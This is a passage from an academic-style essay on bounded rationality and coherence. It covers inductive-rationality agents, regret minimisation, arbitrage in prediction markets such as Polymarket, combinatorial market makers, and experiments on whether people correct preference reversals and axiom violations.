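The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a particular choice, and it has no method for choosing an action. Combining its credences with expected utility does not solve this, because the agent would need credences about what would happen if it took actions it will not take.

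### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from choices instead of credences. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1, which can be read as dollars. It has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

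- No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- Testing: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

In one example, an agent can take $0.60 for certain or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays $1 if the digit is 1. A perfect reasoner would calculate the digit, but this agent does not have the time. One hypothesis recommends taking the $0.60 and correctly predicts that reward every time, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent must estimate its reward at $0.60 or more, and it must earn that much on average to avoid overestimating. A hypothesis that predicted $0.90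 from the bet would be too high by about $0.40 per test on average. If the agent can't compute anything that predicts the digits better than a coin toss, it ends up taking the $0.60 almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so it eventually gets another chance.

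A larger allowance lets reliable hypotheses bid sooner, but it also allows a larger total overestimate. Suppose hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n, an example from Oesterheld and colleagues. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance, which is less than $24 over a million rounds. But a reliable hypothesis that was tenth on the list and promised $0.50 might have to wait about 3 × 10²¹ rounds before its allowance let it bid the full amount. If the allowance were 1/(√n × i²) instead, the wait would be about 660 rounds, but the total overestimate over a million rounds could reach about $3,300, an average of a third of a cent per round.

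An agent that meets both conditions avoids Dutch books in the limit. If it can easily identify an option in each round that guarantees some minimum reward, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those minimums. So if the agent can always refuse a bookmaker's bets and keep 50 cents, it will average at least 50 cents per round in the long run.

This guarantee is weaker than the $360 limit because it covers only the average loss per round. An agent that lost $1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have lost $1,000 after a million rounds, an average of a tenth of a cent per round. Its total loss would grow without limit even as the average kept falling. The conditions also do not require the agent to have coherent credences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could require them.

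The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise the agent would never test a hypothesis that repeats the agent's own calculation, recommends whichever option the agent was about to reject, and promises $1.

### Minimising regret

Regret is an older standard for agents that learn from repeated choices. It is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always following the best rule in a fixed set. A regret-minimising agent reduces its average regret towards zero.

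In the simplest case, the agent can limit its total loss without working out which of its preferences is at fault. Suppose it has 1,000 rules for accepting or refusing offers, and one of them is always right. The agent follows the majority and discards every rule that turns out to be wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes. If no rule is always right, it can give less weight to rules that do badly instead of discarding them. Its total regret then grows, but typically no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

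Low regret does not guarantee a profit. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves that for any trading program with fixed rules and exact orders, there is a series of prices on which it never makes money. The price falls whenever the program holds shares and rises whenever it has bet on a fall. In Svozil's example, a program holds one share, then bets against one share, then does nothing. At prices of $100, $90, $99 and $108.90, it loses $19. Holding one share throughout would have made $8.90, so the program's regret compared with that rule is $27.90. Since no such program can guarantee a gain in every market, a reasonable guarantee has to compare the agent with something it could have done, such as keeping a sure 50 cents or following another rule.

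Defining regret requires specifying what the options the agent did not choose would have paid. Bounded inductive rationality uses only the rewards the agent received. This difference matters when the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which one option always pays $0.50, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program would choose the $0.50 and nothing otherwise. An agent that does not randomise has a regret of $0.50 whichever option it takes. An agent that meets the two conditions for bounded inductive rationality learns to take the $0.50.

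If an agent can randomise in a way its environment cannot predict, it can bring its average regret to zero even here. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always do this in practice. They object to making it a requirement of rationality, because an agent can sometimes minimise its regret only by minimising its reward. In their example, where p is the probability that the agent chooses option 1, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more.

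| Probability of choosing option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.5625 | $0.0625 |
| 1 | $0.75 | $1 | $0.75 | $0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always chooses option 2 and gets 25 cents, when it could have had 75. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice. Philosophers disagree about the right answer. Some would defend option 2 because it never pays less than option 1, whatever the prediction was. But a designer who wants the agent to make money would prefer option 1.

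The objection applies only when the rewards respond to how the agent chooses. A shop that posts the same prices for everyone does not adjust them to one customer's probabilities. In such a setting, a designer can reasonably use a regret-minimising method, which also limits regret after a known number of rounds.

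## Does arbitrage make markets coherent?

A market has many traders and no single set of credences, but its prices can still violate the probability axioms. Suppose an exchange trades two tickets about tomorrow's weather separately. One pays $1 if it rains and the other pays $1 if it does not. Traders have posted these offers to sell:

| Ticket | Cheapest offers | Next cheapest offers |
|---|---|---|
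| Rain | 100 at $0.55 | 300 at $0.58 |
| No rain | 300 at $0.42 | 300 at $0.45 |

Someone who buys one of each pays $0.97 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Economists call this arbitrage, or risk-free profit from inconsistent prices. After 100 pairs, the buyer has guaranteed a $3 profit and bought all the cheap rain tickets. The next pair would cost $0.58 + $0.42 = $1, so the buyer stops. The prices now add up to $1, although the buyer wanted only the profit and needed no opinion about the weather.

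The whole correction fell on the rain ticket because there were fewer offers at its price. Arbitrage therefore gives a rough rule for which credence to change, since prices move most where traders have committed the least money. This works like a ranking by entrenchment, and is sensible if well-informed people bet more. But a rich trader with a bad forecast can keep a price wrong, and arbitrage doesn't correct prices of $0.58 and $0.42 if the real chance of rain is 10%.

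### Measured arbitrage

The best evidence comes from Polymarket, a platform where people trade YES and NO tickets on elections, sport and other events. Polymarket prevents the inconsistency in the weather example by treating an offer to buy YES at 60 cents as an offer to sell NO at 40 cents, so both tickets share one list of orders. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, reconstructed these lists from 308 million messages sent during one week in May 2026. The YES and NO sides mirrored each other except in 20 isolated cases, which they attribute to the data feed.

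An election with several candidates is different, because each candidate has a separate list of orders and only arbitrageurs keep the prices consistent with each other. Suppose NO tickets on three candidates cost $0.55, $0.65 and $0.75. Exactly two of the three must lose, so buying one of each costs $1.95 and pays $2.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025:

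| Strategy | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO on the same claim for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling YES and NO on the same claim for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying YES on the possible outcomes of one event | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO on the possible outcomes of one event | $17.3 million |
| Selling tickets on the possible outcomes of one event | $0.6 million |
| Trading between separate but logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

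The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each, and the top ten together made $8.2 million. Some of these accounts traded so often that they were probably automated.

Much of the $40 million may have come from risky trades. Saguillo and colleagues treated an account's trades within about an hour as parts of one strategy. A trader who bought YES, waited for the price to move and then bought NO would count as an arbitrageur, although the price could have moved the other way. The researchers also counted trades as arbitrage when they left out unlikely outcomes, although those outcomes could have happened.

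Gebele and colleagues used a stricter test for events with several outcomes. They counted a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or bought tickets and exchanged them within seconds through Polymarket's conversion tool. For the same year they found $291,424 in profits, about 1% of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues estimated for such events. The stricter test misses arbitrageurs who worked more slowly, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

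Over their whole sample, Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million in arbitrage profit, nearly all of it from conversions. Ten addresses made about three-quarters of the conversion profit. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024 but had dropped to 8 cents by early 2026. More competition would explain this drop, though the mix of markets also changed.

Some gaps between prices on basketball games close quickly. A team that wins by two or more points has also won, so a ticket on winning by two or more should never cost more than a ticket on winning. If it does, an arbitrageur can, for example, buy "the team wins" for $0.60 and "the team does not win by two or more" for $0.39. At least one ticket must pay $1, and both pay if the team wins by exactly one point.

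Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked for such gaps every four or five seconds across 173 games. They found 290, mostly in the last minutes of play. The gaps during play lasted a median of 16 seconds. The median return was about 1%. Someone who put up to $100 into every gap would have made only $560, because in three-quarters of cases the offers ran out before the $100 was spent, typically after about 15 tickets. None of the pairs paid twice. These prices were almost coherent, and the exceptions were too small to attract anyone with much money.

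### Why some gaps last

Polymarket's conversion tool works in only one direction. With candidates A, B and C, a NO ticket on A and a NO ticket on B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, the same as a dollar plus a YES ticket on C. The tool lets a trader immediately exchange the two NO tickets for the dollar and the YES ticket, but not the reverse. If NO tickets are too cheap, an arbitrageur can therefore buy them, convert them and have the money back in minutes, but if YES tickets are too cheap, the arbitrageur has to buy one on every candidate and wait for the election.

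Gebele and colleagues examined order data from April and May 2026 and found 2,098 episodes in which YES tickets were too cheap and only 36 in which NO tickets were. Before Polymarket had the tool, the two kinds were about equally common. They do not treat this shift as proof, because the platform also changed in other ways, but we would expect it if arbitrage depends on getting the money back quickly. Many gaps also lasted far longer than those in basketball. Of the 624 episodes whose length they examined, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes.

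Traders who wait for a payout give up what their money could earn elsewhere. A set of YES tickets that costs $0.95 and pays $1 in a year returns 5.3%, which is hardly worth the trouble if a savings account pays 4%. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that prices on such platforms are therefore discounted probabilities. On this view, a test that only adds up prices could wrongly flag three candidates priced at $0.40, $0.30 and $0.25 as incoherent. Traders may have credences of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which add up to 1, and take 5% off each for the delay.

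Price gaps are also common between platforms. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% had an equivalent or logically related contract elsewhere. Even in the busiest of these markets, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from consistency after trading costs. An arbitrageur can't cancel a contract on one platform against a contract on another, and so has to pay for both and hold them until the event.

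The two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, both had a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US presidential election. Before election night, their prices differed by about 3 cents on average and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods, even though people had traded more than $4 billion on the two contracts. But Polymarket's contract depended on news networks calling the race, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated. An arbitrageur with a YES ticket on Polymarket and a NO ticket on Kalshi would have lost both bets if the networks had called the race against Trump and he had taken office anyway.

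The two platforms also offered contracts on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used readings from Central Park and Polymarket used readings from LaGuardia Airport. A loss detector has the same difficulty telling whether two options are the same.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that arbitrage can fail to correct prices just when they are most inconsistent, because arbitrageurs usually trade with other people's money. Suppose a fund spends $950 of its investors' money on 1,000 pairs of tickets, and each pair will pay $1. The price of a pair then falls to 85 cents. The fund will still make $50 if it waits, but its accounts show a loss of $100. If investors withdraw their money, the fund has to sell, which pushes the price even lower. Although a buyer could now make at least 15 cents a pair instead of 5, the people who understand the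 opportunity have the least money to spend on it.

If an agent relies on traders to expose its inconsistencies, a long period without losses is poor evidence that it is coherent. Its inconsistencies may be too small, too slow to pay off or too risky for anyone to exploit.

### Markets that do their own arbitrage

Some exchanges use a market maker, which is a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. The economist Robin Hanson designed a common pricing rule for them. If the market maker has sold θᵢ tickets on outcome i, the price of another is

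pᵢ = exp(θᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/b)

where a larger b makes prices move more slowly. With two outcomes and b = 100, both prices start at $0.50. After someone buys 50 rain tickets, rain costs $0.62 and no rain costs $0.38. Because the formula divides by the total, the prices always add up to 1 and leave nothing to arbitrage. This is global enforcement for a single question.

Prices are harder to keep coherent when questions are logically linked. An exact market maker for a US presidential election would need a price for every combination of winners in 50 states and the District of Columbia, about 2 quadrillion outcomes. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock point out in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (2012) that even detecting an inconsistency can be NP-hard. If two tickets together cost more than $1, this allows arbitrage only if they cannot both pay out, and checking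 that is a satisfiability problem. Calculating exact prices under Hanson's rule is harder still, even if people can bet only on pairs of states.

Exchanges usually avoid the problem by pricing each ticket separately. On Intrade, an Irish exchange, a ticket on Mitt Romney winning all of the first five Republican primaries, including Iowa, could cost more than one on him winning Iowa. Separate pricing also exposes the market maker to larger losses. With b = 100, the market maker can lose at most $69.31 on a market with two outcomes, or about $3,535 on 51 separate state markets. It could lose no more than that on one exact market for all the combinations. But if it also sold tickets on 1,000 combinations in separate markets, it could lose about $69,000 more.

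*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) reports that Hanson suggested running market makers on small, overlapping groups of events and letting traders make the prices consistent through arbitrage. That would be reactive repair by outsiders. Dudík and colleagues instead have the market maker do the arbitrage itself. It quotes prices as if the markets were separate, then checks them against a list of simple rules that all coherent prices obey. When prices break a rule, it trades to profit from the violation until they comply.

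For example, suppose a trader buys tickets on the Democrats winning all three of Ohio, Pennsylvania and Florida until the price reaches $0.62, while a ticket on Ohio alone costs $0.55. The market maker buys Ohio and sells the combination. If the two markets have the same b, both prices settle at about $0.585. The repair also spreads information, since someone who knows something about all three states has raised the price of Ohio without betting on it directly.

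The list of rules is incomplete, so some arbitrage can remain. Dudík and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 probability estimates from a survey about the 2008 presidential election, and reported that removing arbitrage helped the market combine people's information. A public market on the 2012 US elections later used the method and let users build any of millions of predictions. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues describe this market in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*.

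Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, added a slower step that tries to remove all the arbitrage. It uses the fact that coherent prices are weighted averages of the payoffs in possible outcomes:

1. Start with a few possible outcomes, and find the weighted average of their payoffs that is closest to the current prices.
2. Use an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best solution in whole numbers, to find the possible outcome that would most help to bring the average closer.
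3. Add this outcome to the list and repeat.
4. Stop once moving to the new prices would capture at least a chosen share of the available guaranteed profit.

The distance in the first step equals the largest profit a trader could guarantee from the current prices. When a new order interrupts the calculation, the market maker moves its prices only if the move cannot lose money.

Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, whose 63 games had 2⁶³ possible outcomes, or about 9 quintillion. Some bets were logically linked. For example, Duke and Cornell could not both win five games, because they would have met in the fifth round if both had got that far. Separate markets could still price Duke winning at least five games at $0.60 and Cornell doing so at $0.50, although coherent prices would total at most $1.

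With a 30-minute limit, the full calculation first finished after 45 games had ended. The 18 remaining games had 262,144 possible outcomes, few enough for a computer to list one by one. The experiment therefore does not show that full coherence is practical when there are far too many outcomes to list, though a faster computer or a longer limit would have let the calculation finish earlier in the tournament.

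Forecasts became more accurate once the full step began to work. Kroer and colleagues scored them by the logarithm of the price the market had given to the actual outcome. Compared with the 2012 method, the average score across all questions improved by a median of 38%, and the score for the combinations that people had bet on improved by 9%. Over the whole tournament, the gains were only about 3% and 2%. From early on, the new method's solver helped by quickly identifying tickets whose value followed from games already played and fixing their prices at $0 or $1.

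The most workable design was therefore a mixture in which the market maker enforced coherence within each small question, removed simple inconsistencies between questions after each trade, and attempted full coherence when time allowed.

### Do markets punish incoherent people?

Prices can be coherent even when traders are not. Suppose someone wants on Monday to save Friday's bonus but knows that by Friday they may want to spend it. The only bank charges $10 on Monday to lock the money away and $10 on Friday to unlock it. A customer who pays both fees still has the bonus but is $20 poorer. If several banks compete, they can undercut each other until the fees barely cover the cost of the paperwork. The customer still changes their mind but loses almost nothing.

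Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that consumers in a competitive market never make a series of trades that leaves them strictly worse off, even if a monopolist could have exploited them. This holds for any preferences that treat each period separately, and for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds a condition about the cost of trading. If locking and unlocking the bonus actually costs a bank $2 each time, a customer can still lose $4. But a customer who foresaw the change of mind would not have paid for the lock, so such losses are plausible only when people misjudge their future behaviour.

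This weakens Omohundro's claim that markets make agents more rational by exploiting their flaws. When competition removes the profit from exploiting an inconsistency, it also removes the loss that would have prompted the agent to change. In such a market, a reactive repair program might never run, and perhaps would not be needed.

Competition offers less protection to people who misjudge what they are buying. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies buyers who ask one earlier buyer of a lottery how it went, and buy if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has an even chance of paying $3 or nothing. Half the newcomers will ask a winner and buy a ticket, losing 50 cents on average.

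Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can occur through speculation in a worthless asset. Someone who bought it for $1 and sold it for $2 can truthfully report a profit, which persuades the next buyer to pay more. Eventually someone is left holding it. The buyers draw the wrong conclusion from their evidence, a mistake that resembles Larry's belief about the buses. They need not have cyclic preferences or violate the probability axioms, and most of their losses are not certain in advance. Laibson and Yariv's theorem allows for people who are wrong about themselves, which is a different error from being wrong about the asset.

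### Who keeps the profit

The traders who posted the weather offers may each have thought their own price was fair. One sold a rain ticket for $0.55 and the other sold a no-rain ticket for $0.42, and neither was certain to lose. Together they received $0.97 and owed $1, so they lost 3 cents to the arbitrageur on each pair. That money stayed within the market as the arbitrageur's reward for finding the inconsistency. An agent that sold both tickets because of its own credences would bear the whole loss, and the money would go to whoever found its mistake.

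Trading also corrects a market's prices automatically, because each purchase uses up a cheap offer. An agent's credences do not change just because someone has bet against them, so the agent needs a separate rule to repair them.

A designer can let an agent keep arbitrage profits by copying Dudík and colleagues' market maker, which trades against its own inconsistent prices and so recovers money that outside arbitrageurs would otherwise have taken. Logical induction does something similar by simulating traders before it publishes its prices. An agent with its own arbitrageur uses computing time to find inconsistencies instead of losing bets to outsiders, but it can remove only those it finds before an outsider does.

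## Do people correct their inconsistencies?

People often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found it by offering people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a higher chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. People chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

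Several experiments have used this pair:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose someone prefers the safer bet, but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, let them swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.50. The person loses $2.50 without playing either bet.

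They could remove the inconsistency by choosing the long shot, lowering its price below $3.50, or raising the price of the safer bet above $6. The last repair would be foolish, since the safer bet can win at most $4. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation of the reversals supports lowering the price of the long shot. They think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward. If people adjust too little, the $16 prize makes the long shot's price too high, while their choice between the two bets may be sound.

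Psychologists had found preference reversals which, taken at face value, suggested that people do not maximise anything, even in very simple choices. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit this result, but the reversals persisted.

Careless mistakes could also cause some reversals in people with stable preferences. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, random error cannot explain the reversals when the gambles are hypothetical. But when the experimenters played the gambles out, the answers were compatible with stable preferences and random error, even if nobody received any money. The paper's suggested explanation is that people could keep score. If so, seeing the results of their choices can make people more consistent even when no money is at stake.

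People's choices can also conflict with each other. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported violations of transitivity in 1969, but Michel Regenwetter and colleagues concluded in 2011 that most such data are compatible with transitive preferences that vary. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. They choose A over B on two days out of three, and they choose B over C and C over A just as often. Their usual choices form a cycle, although their ranking is transitive every day. A trader who kept coming back could still profit from the changes, as with the agent whose preferences drifted from month to month.

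### When someone trades on the inconsistency

In a recorded interview, a subject preferred bet B to bet A, but valued B at 400 points and A at 550. When the interviewer called this contradictory, the subject said that perhaps they just liked to go with the sure thing. The interviewer pressed them to lower the price of A below 400. The subject objected that this would be wrong, because A was not worth less. The interviewer then proposed a money pump game.

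*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) and *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) describe experiments that put subjects through trades exploiting their preference reversals. The second paper's title indicates that the reversals subsided. But subjects might have learned only that this experimenter would trade against their prices, and gone back to reversing their preferences elsewhere.

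Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that market-like discipline also made people more consistent in a separate setting without a market, even when the choices there were hypothetical or involved environmental lotteries instead of money. People stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. To remove the reversal, they had to lower the price of the long shot by a larger proportion than the price of the other bet. A general loss of confidence would not explain this, because someone who halved both prices in the example, to $3 and $1.75, would still price the long shot higher.

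These people made a small change, adjusting their prices and not their choices, but they applied it to gambles on which nobody had exploited them. A reactive repair program that edited one stored price would not extend the correction to other gambles. To do so, it would have to correct the method that produced the price, for instance by giving less weight to the size of the prize. This would prevent more losses if the method was at fault, but would spoil good prices if the diagnosis was wrong.

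### Does market experience help?

Ordinary markets seldom single out one person's inconsistency and trade against it until it disappears. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, discuss evidence that anomalies decay when people trade repeatedly, but consider money-pump experiments weak support for this. Besides reversals, they study people's tendency to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Someone might pay at most $3 for a mug but refuse to sell it for less than $6. A trader cannot pump this person by buying and selling mugs, because the trader would have to buy at $6 or more and sell at $3 or less. The person loses only by missing worthwhile trades.

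Experimenters can also prevent some preference reversals by changing how they ask for a valuation. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found fewer reversals with choice tasks than with pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone.

Market experience can also create inconsistencies. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found in 2009 that it removed some anomalies but introduced others, depending on the kind of experience. We would expect this if people respond to their latest results instead of working out what they want. Someone who has just lost money on a long shot may price the next one too low, which replaces one inconsistency with its opposite.

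Experienced traders might also be more consistent because inconsistent ones have left the market. If 40 of 100 traders are inconsistent and 30 of those 40 leave, the inconsistent share falls from 40% to 14%, even though no trader has become more consistent. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) distinguish this filtering from the market making individuals more rational, and they report considerable evidence that the market does make individuals more rational.

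### Showing people the argument

People can correct an inconsistency without losing any money. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage choices like those in the earlier table of lotteries, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Savage then rearranged the lotteries to show what each pair had in common, changed one of his answers, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine the structure of this reasoning and relate it to economists' claims that people who break the axioms have consistent underlying preferences.

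Savage had a theory to defend, so psychologists and economists wanted to know whether other people would also correct their choices. Mongin (2019) describes the early attempts to find out. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business people to make similar choices, then showed them two written answers supposedly from other participants, one defending the independence axiom and the other the appeal of certainty. He then interviewed each person and found that they moved towards the axiom. But they may have taken his explanations as a hint about the right answer.

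Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with another round of choices in 1974. After the first round, each person read an argument against their choice. In the final round, 17 of the 29 subjects chose as Allais would have predicted. In a second experiment, different people rated the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices mostly followed expected utility. Mongin thinks Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two results. In another 1974 study, Herbert Moskowitz let subjects discuss the problem among themselves. They moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept their original choices.

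*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points out that two larger experiments have since confirmed that violations of independence persist after people see the argument against them. In one experiment, which used real payments, 60 of the 147 participants initially violated the axiom and 87 obeyed it. Each then read the argument for the other side. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to obeying the axiom, but 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it, so the number of violators rose from 60 to 61.

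The arguments did change the kind of violation. Before reading them, people violated the axiom about equally often in Allais's direction and in the opposite one. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. Nobody had offered a reason for the opposite pattern, and most people who showed it gave it up. The argument for independence therefore seems better at correcting slips than at persuading people who have a reason to value certainty.

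### Letting people choose their own rules

Someone who changes a choice after reading an expert's argument might only be deferring to the expert. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided this by confronting people with rules that they had picked themselves. The experiment had three stages:

1. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, decided which rules should make choices for them. Someone who picked transitivity, for example, and later chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of C. The list also contained the opposite of each rule, so that Nielsen and Rehbeck could tell whether people would accept any rule at all.
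2. Subjects chose between lotteries that earlier research suggested would tempt people to break the rules.
3. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule they had picked, they saw the conflict on a screen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

On average, about 85% of subjects picked each rule, compared with 11% for its opposite. But wanting to follow a rule did not help subjects follow it. They broke the rules they had picked 30% of the time and the rules they had not picked 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Although they had endorsed the rules in advance, they still needed to find and fix their violations one by one.

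The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way. A few ended in some other way, such as a new choice that still broke the rule.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| An option chosen from three also wins against one of the others alone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
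| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a part that two lotteries share does not affect the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The total depends heavily on dominance, the last rule, which accounts for 41% of the violations. If each rule counted equally, the share of cases in which people changed their choices to fit the rule would be 57%.

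Subjects left more than a third of conflicts unresolved, even right after seeing them explained. Tiredness may be part of the reason. In a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to decline a rule, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last. If people tire of fixing inconsistencies, the order in which they discover them will affect which ones they fix.

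Subjects also dealt with each conflict separately, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not show them any new conflicts that their changes had created. The 47% is therefore the share of violations that subjects repaired, and it does not measure how coherent their preferences were at the end.

### Are the corrections genuine?

A person might change a choice to fit a rule just because the rule is on the screen. The opposite rules help test for this, since nobody has a good reason to correct a choice to fit a bad rule. Subjects who had picked an opposite rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases, well below the 47% for the real rules. But the gap varied by rule, and for dominance it reversed. Subjects changed their choices to fit the real dominance rule 29% of the time and its opposite 44% of the time, although the second figure is based on only 16 violations.

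In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence alone. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases, and to fit its opposite also in 31%. Subjects with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) than to drop it (17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). This makes it hard to treat conformity with independence as a sign of careful thought.

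Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original laboratory data, giving equal weight to each person who had picked and broken a given rule. Only transitivity and the rule about choosing from three options prompted significantly more correction than their opposites. The reanalysis found no robust difference for the other four rules. For the rule about making the same choice each time, this may only reflect a lack of data, since few people picked its opposite.

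They then tested the rule about three options on 451 new subjects online. People again corrected more violations of the real rule than of its opposite, but they corrected few of either:

| Experiment | Picked the rule | Picked its opposite | Violations of the rule corrected | Violations of the opposite corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in a laboratory | 83% | 12% | 71% | 17% |
| Replication, online | 78% | 51% | 21% | 7% |

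About half of the online subjects chose a rule that is nearly the opposite of a sensible one, which suggests that many were not paying close attention. The new result supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's claim for this rule, but also suggests that people in less careful settings don't correct most of their mistakes.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people seldom correct violations of independence either because they reject the axiom or because it involves combining lotteries, which makes violations hard to recognise. The laboratory figures fit the second explanation better, because people who rejected the axiom should have dropped the axiom when they saw the conflict, and subjects did so in only 16% of cases. The experiment with 147 people is better evidence for the first explanation, because its arguments addressed the actual lotteries and many people still sided with Allais. Each explanation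 may be right for some people.

### Violations that people stand by

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had picked a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) let everyone revise, and let them revise all their choices about a rule together. It also removed the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the real rules look better by comparison.

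They chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In this pair, a random draw determines which column applies:

| Lottery | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but X has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Y only a 38% chance. X therefore dominates Y. But if the outcome in the last column occurs, someone who chose X gets nothing and knows that Y would have paid €30. A person who hates such regret might choose Y. Herweg and colleagues note that 42% of 90 subjects chose Y in an earlier experiment, where the prizes were a third as large and in pounds.

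Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed their choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and did not endorse it at the end. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify almost half of their subjects, of whom 24% never violated a rule, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% intentionally violated at least one rule. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except dominance.

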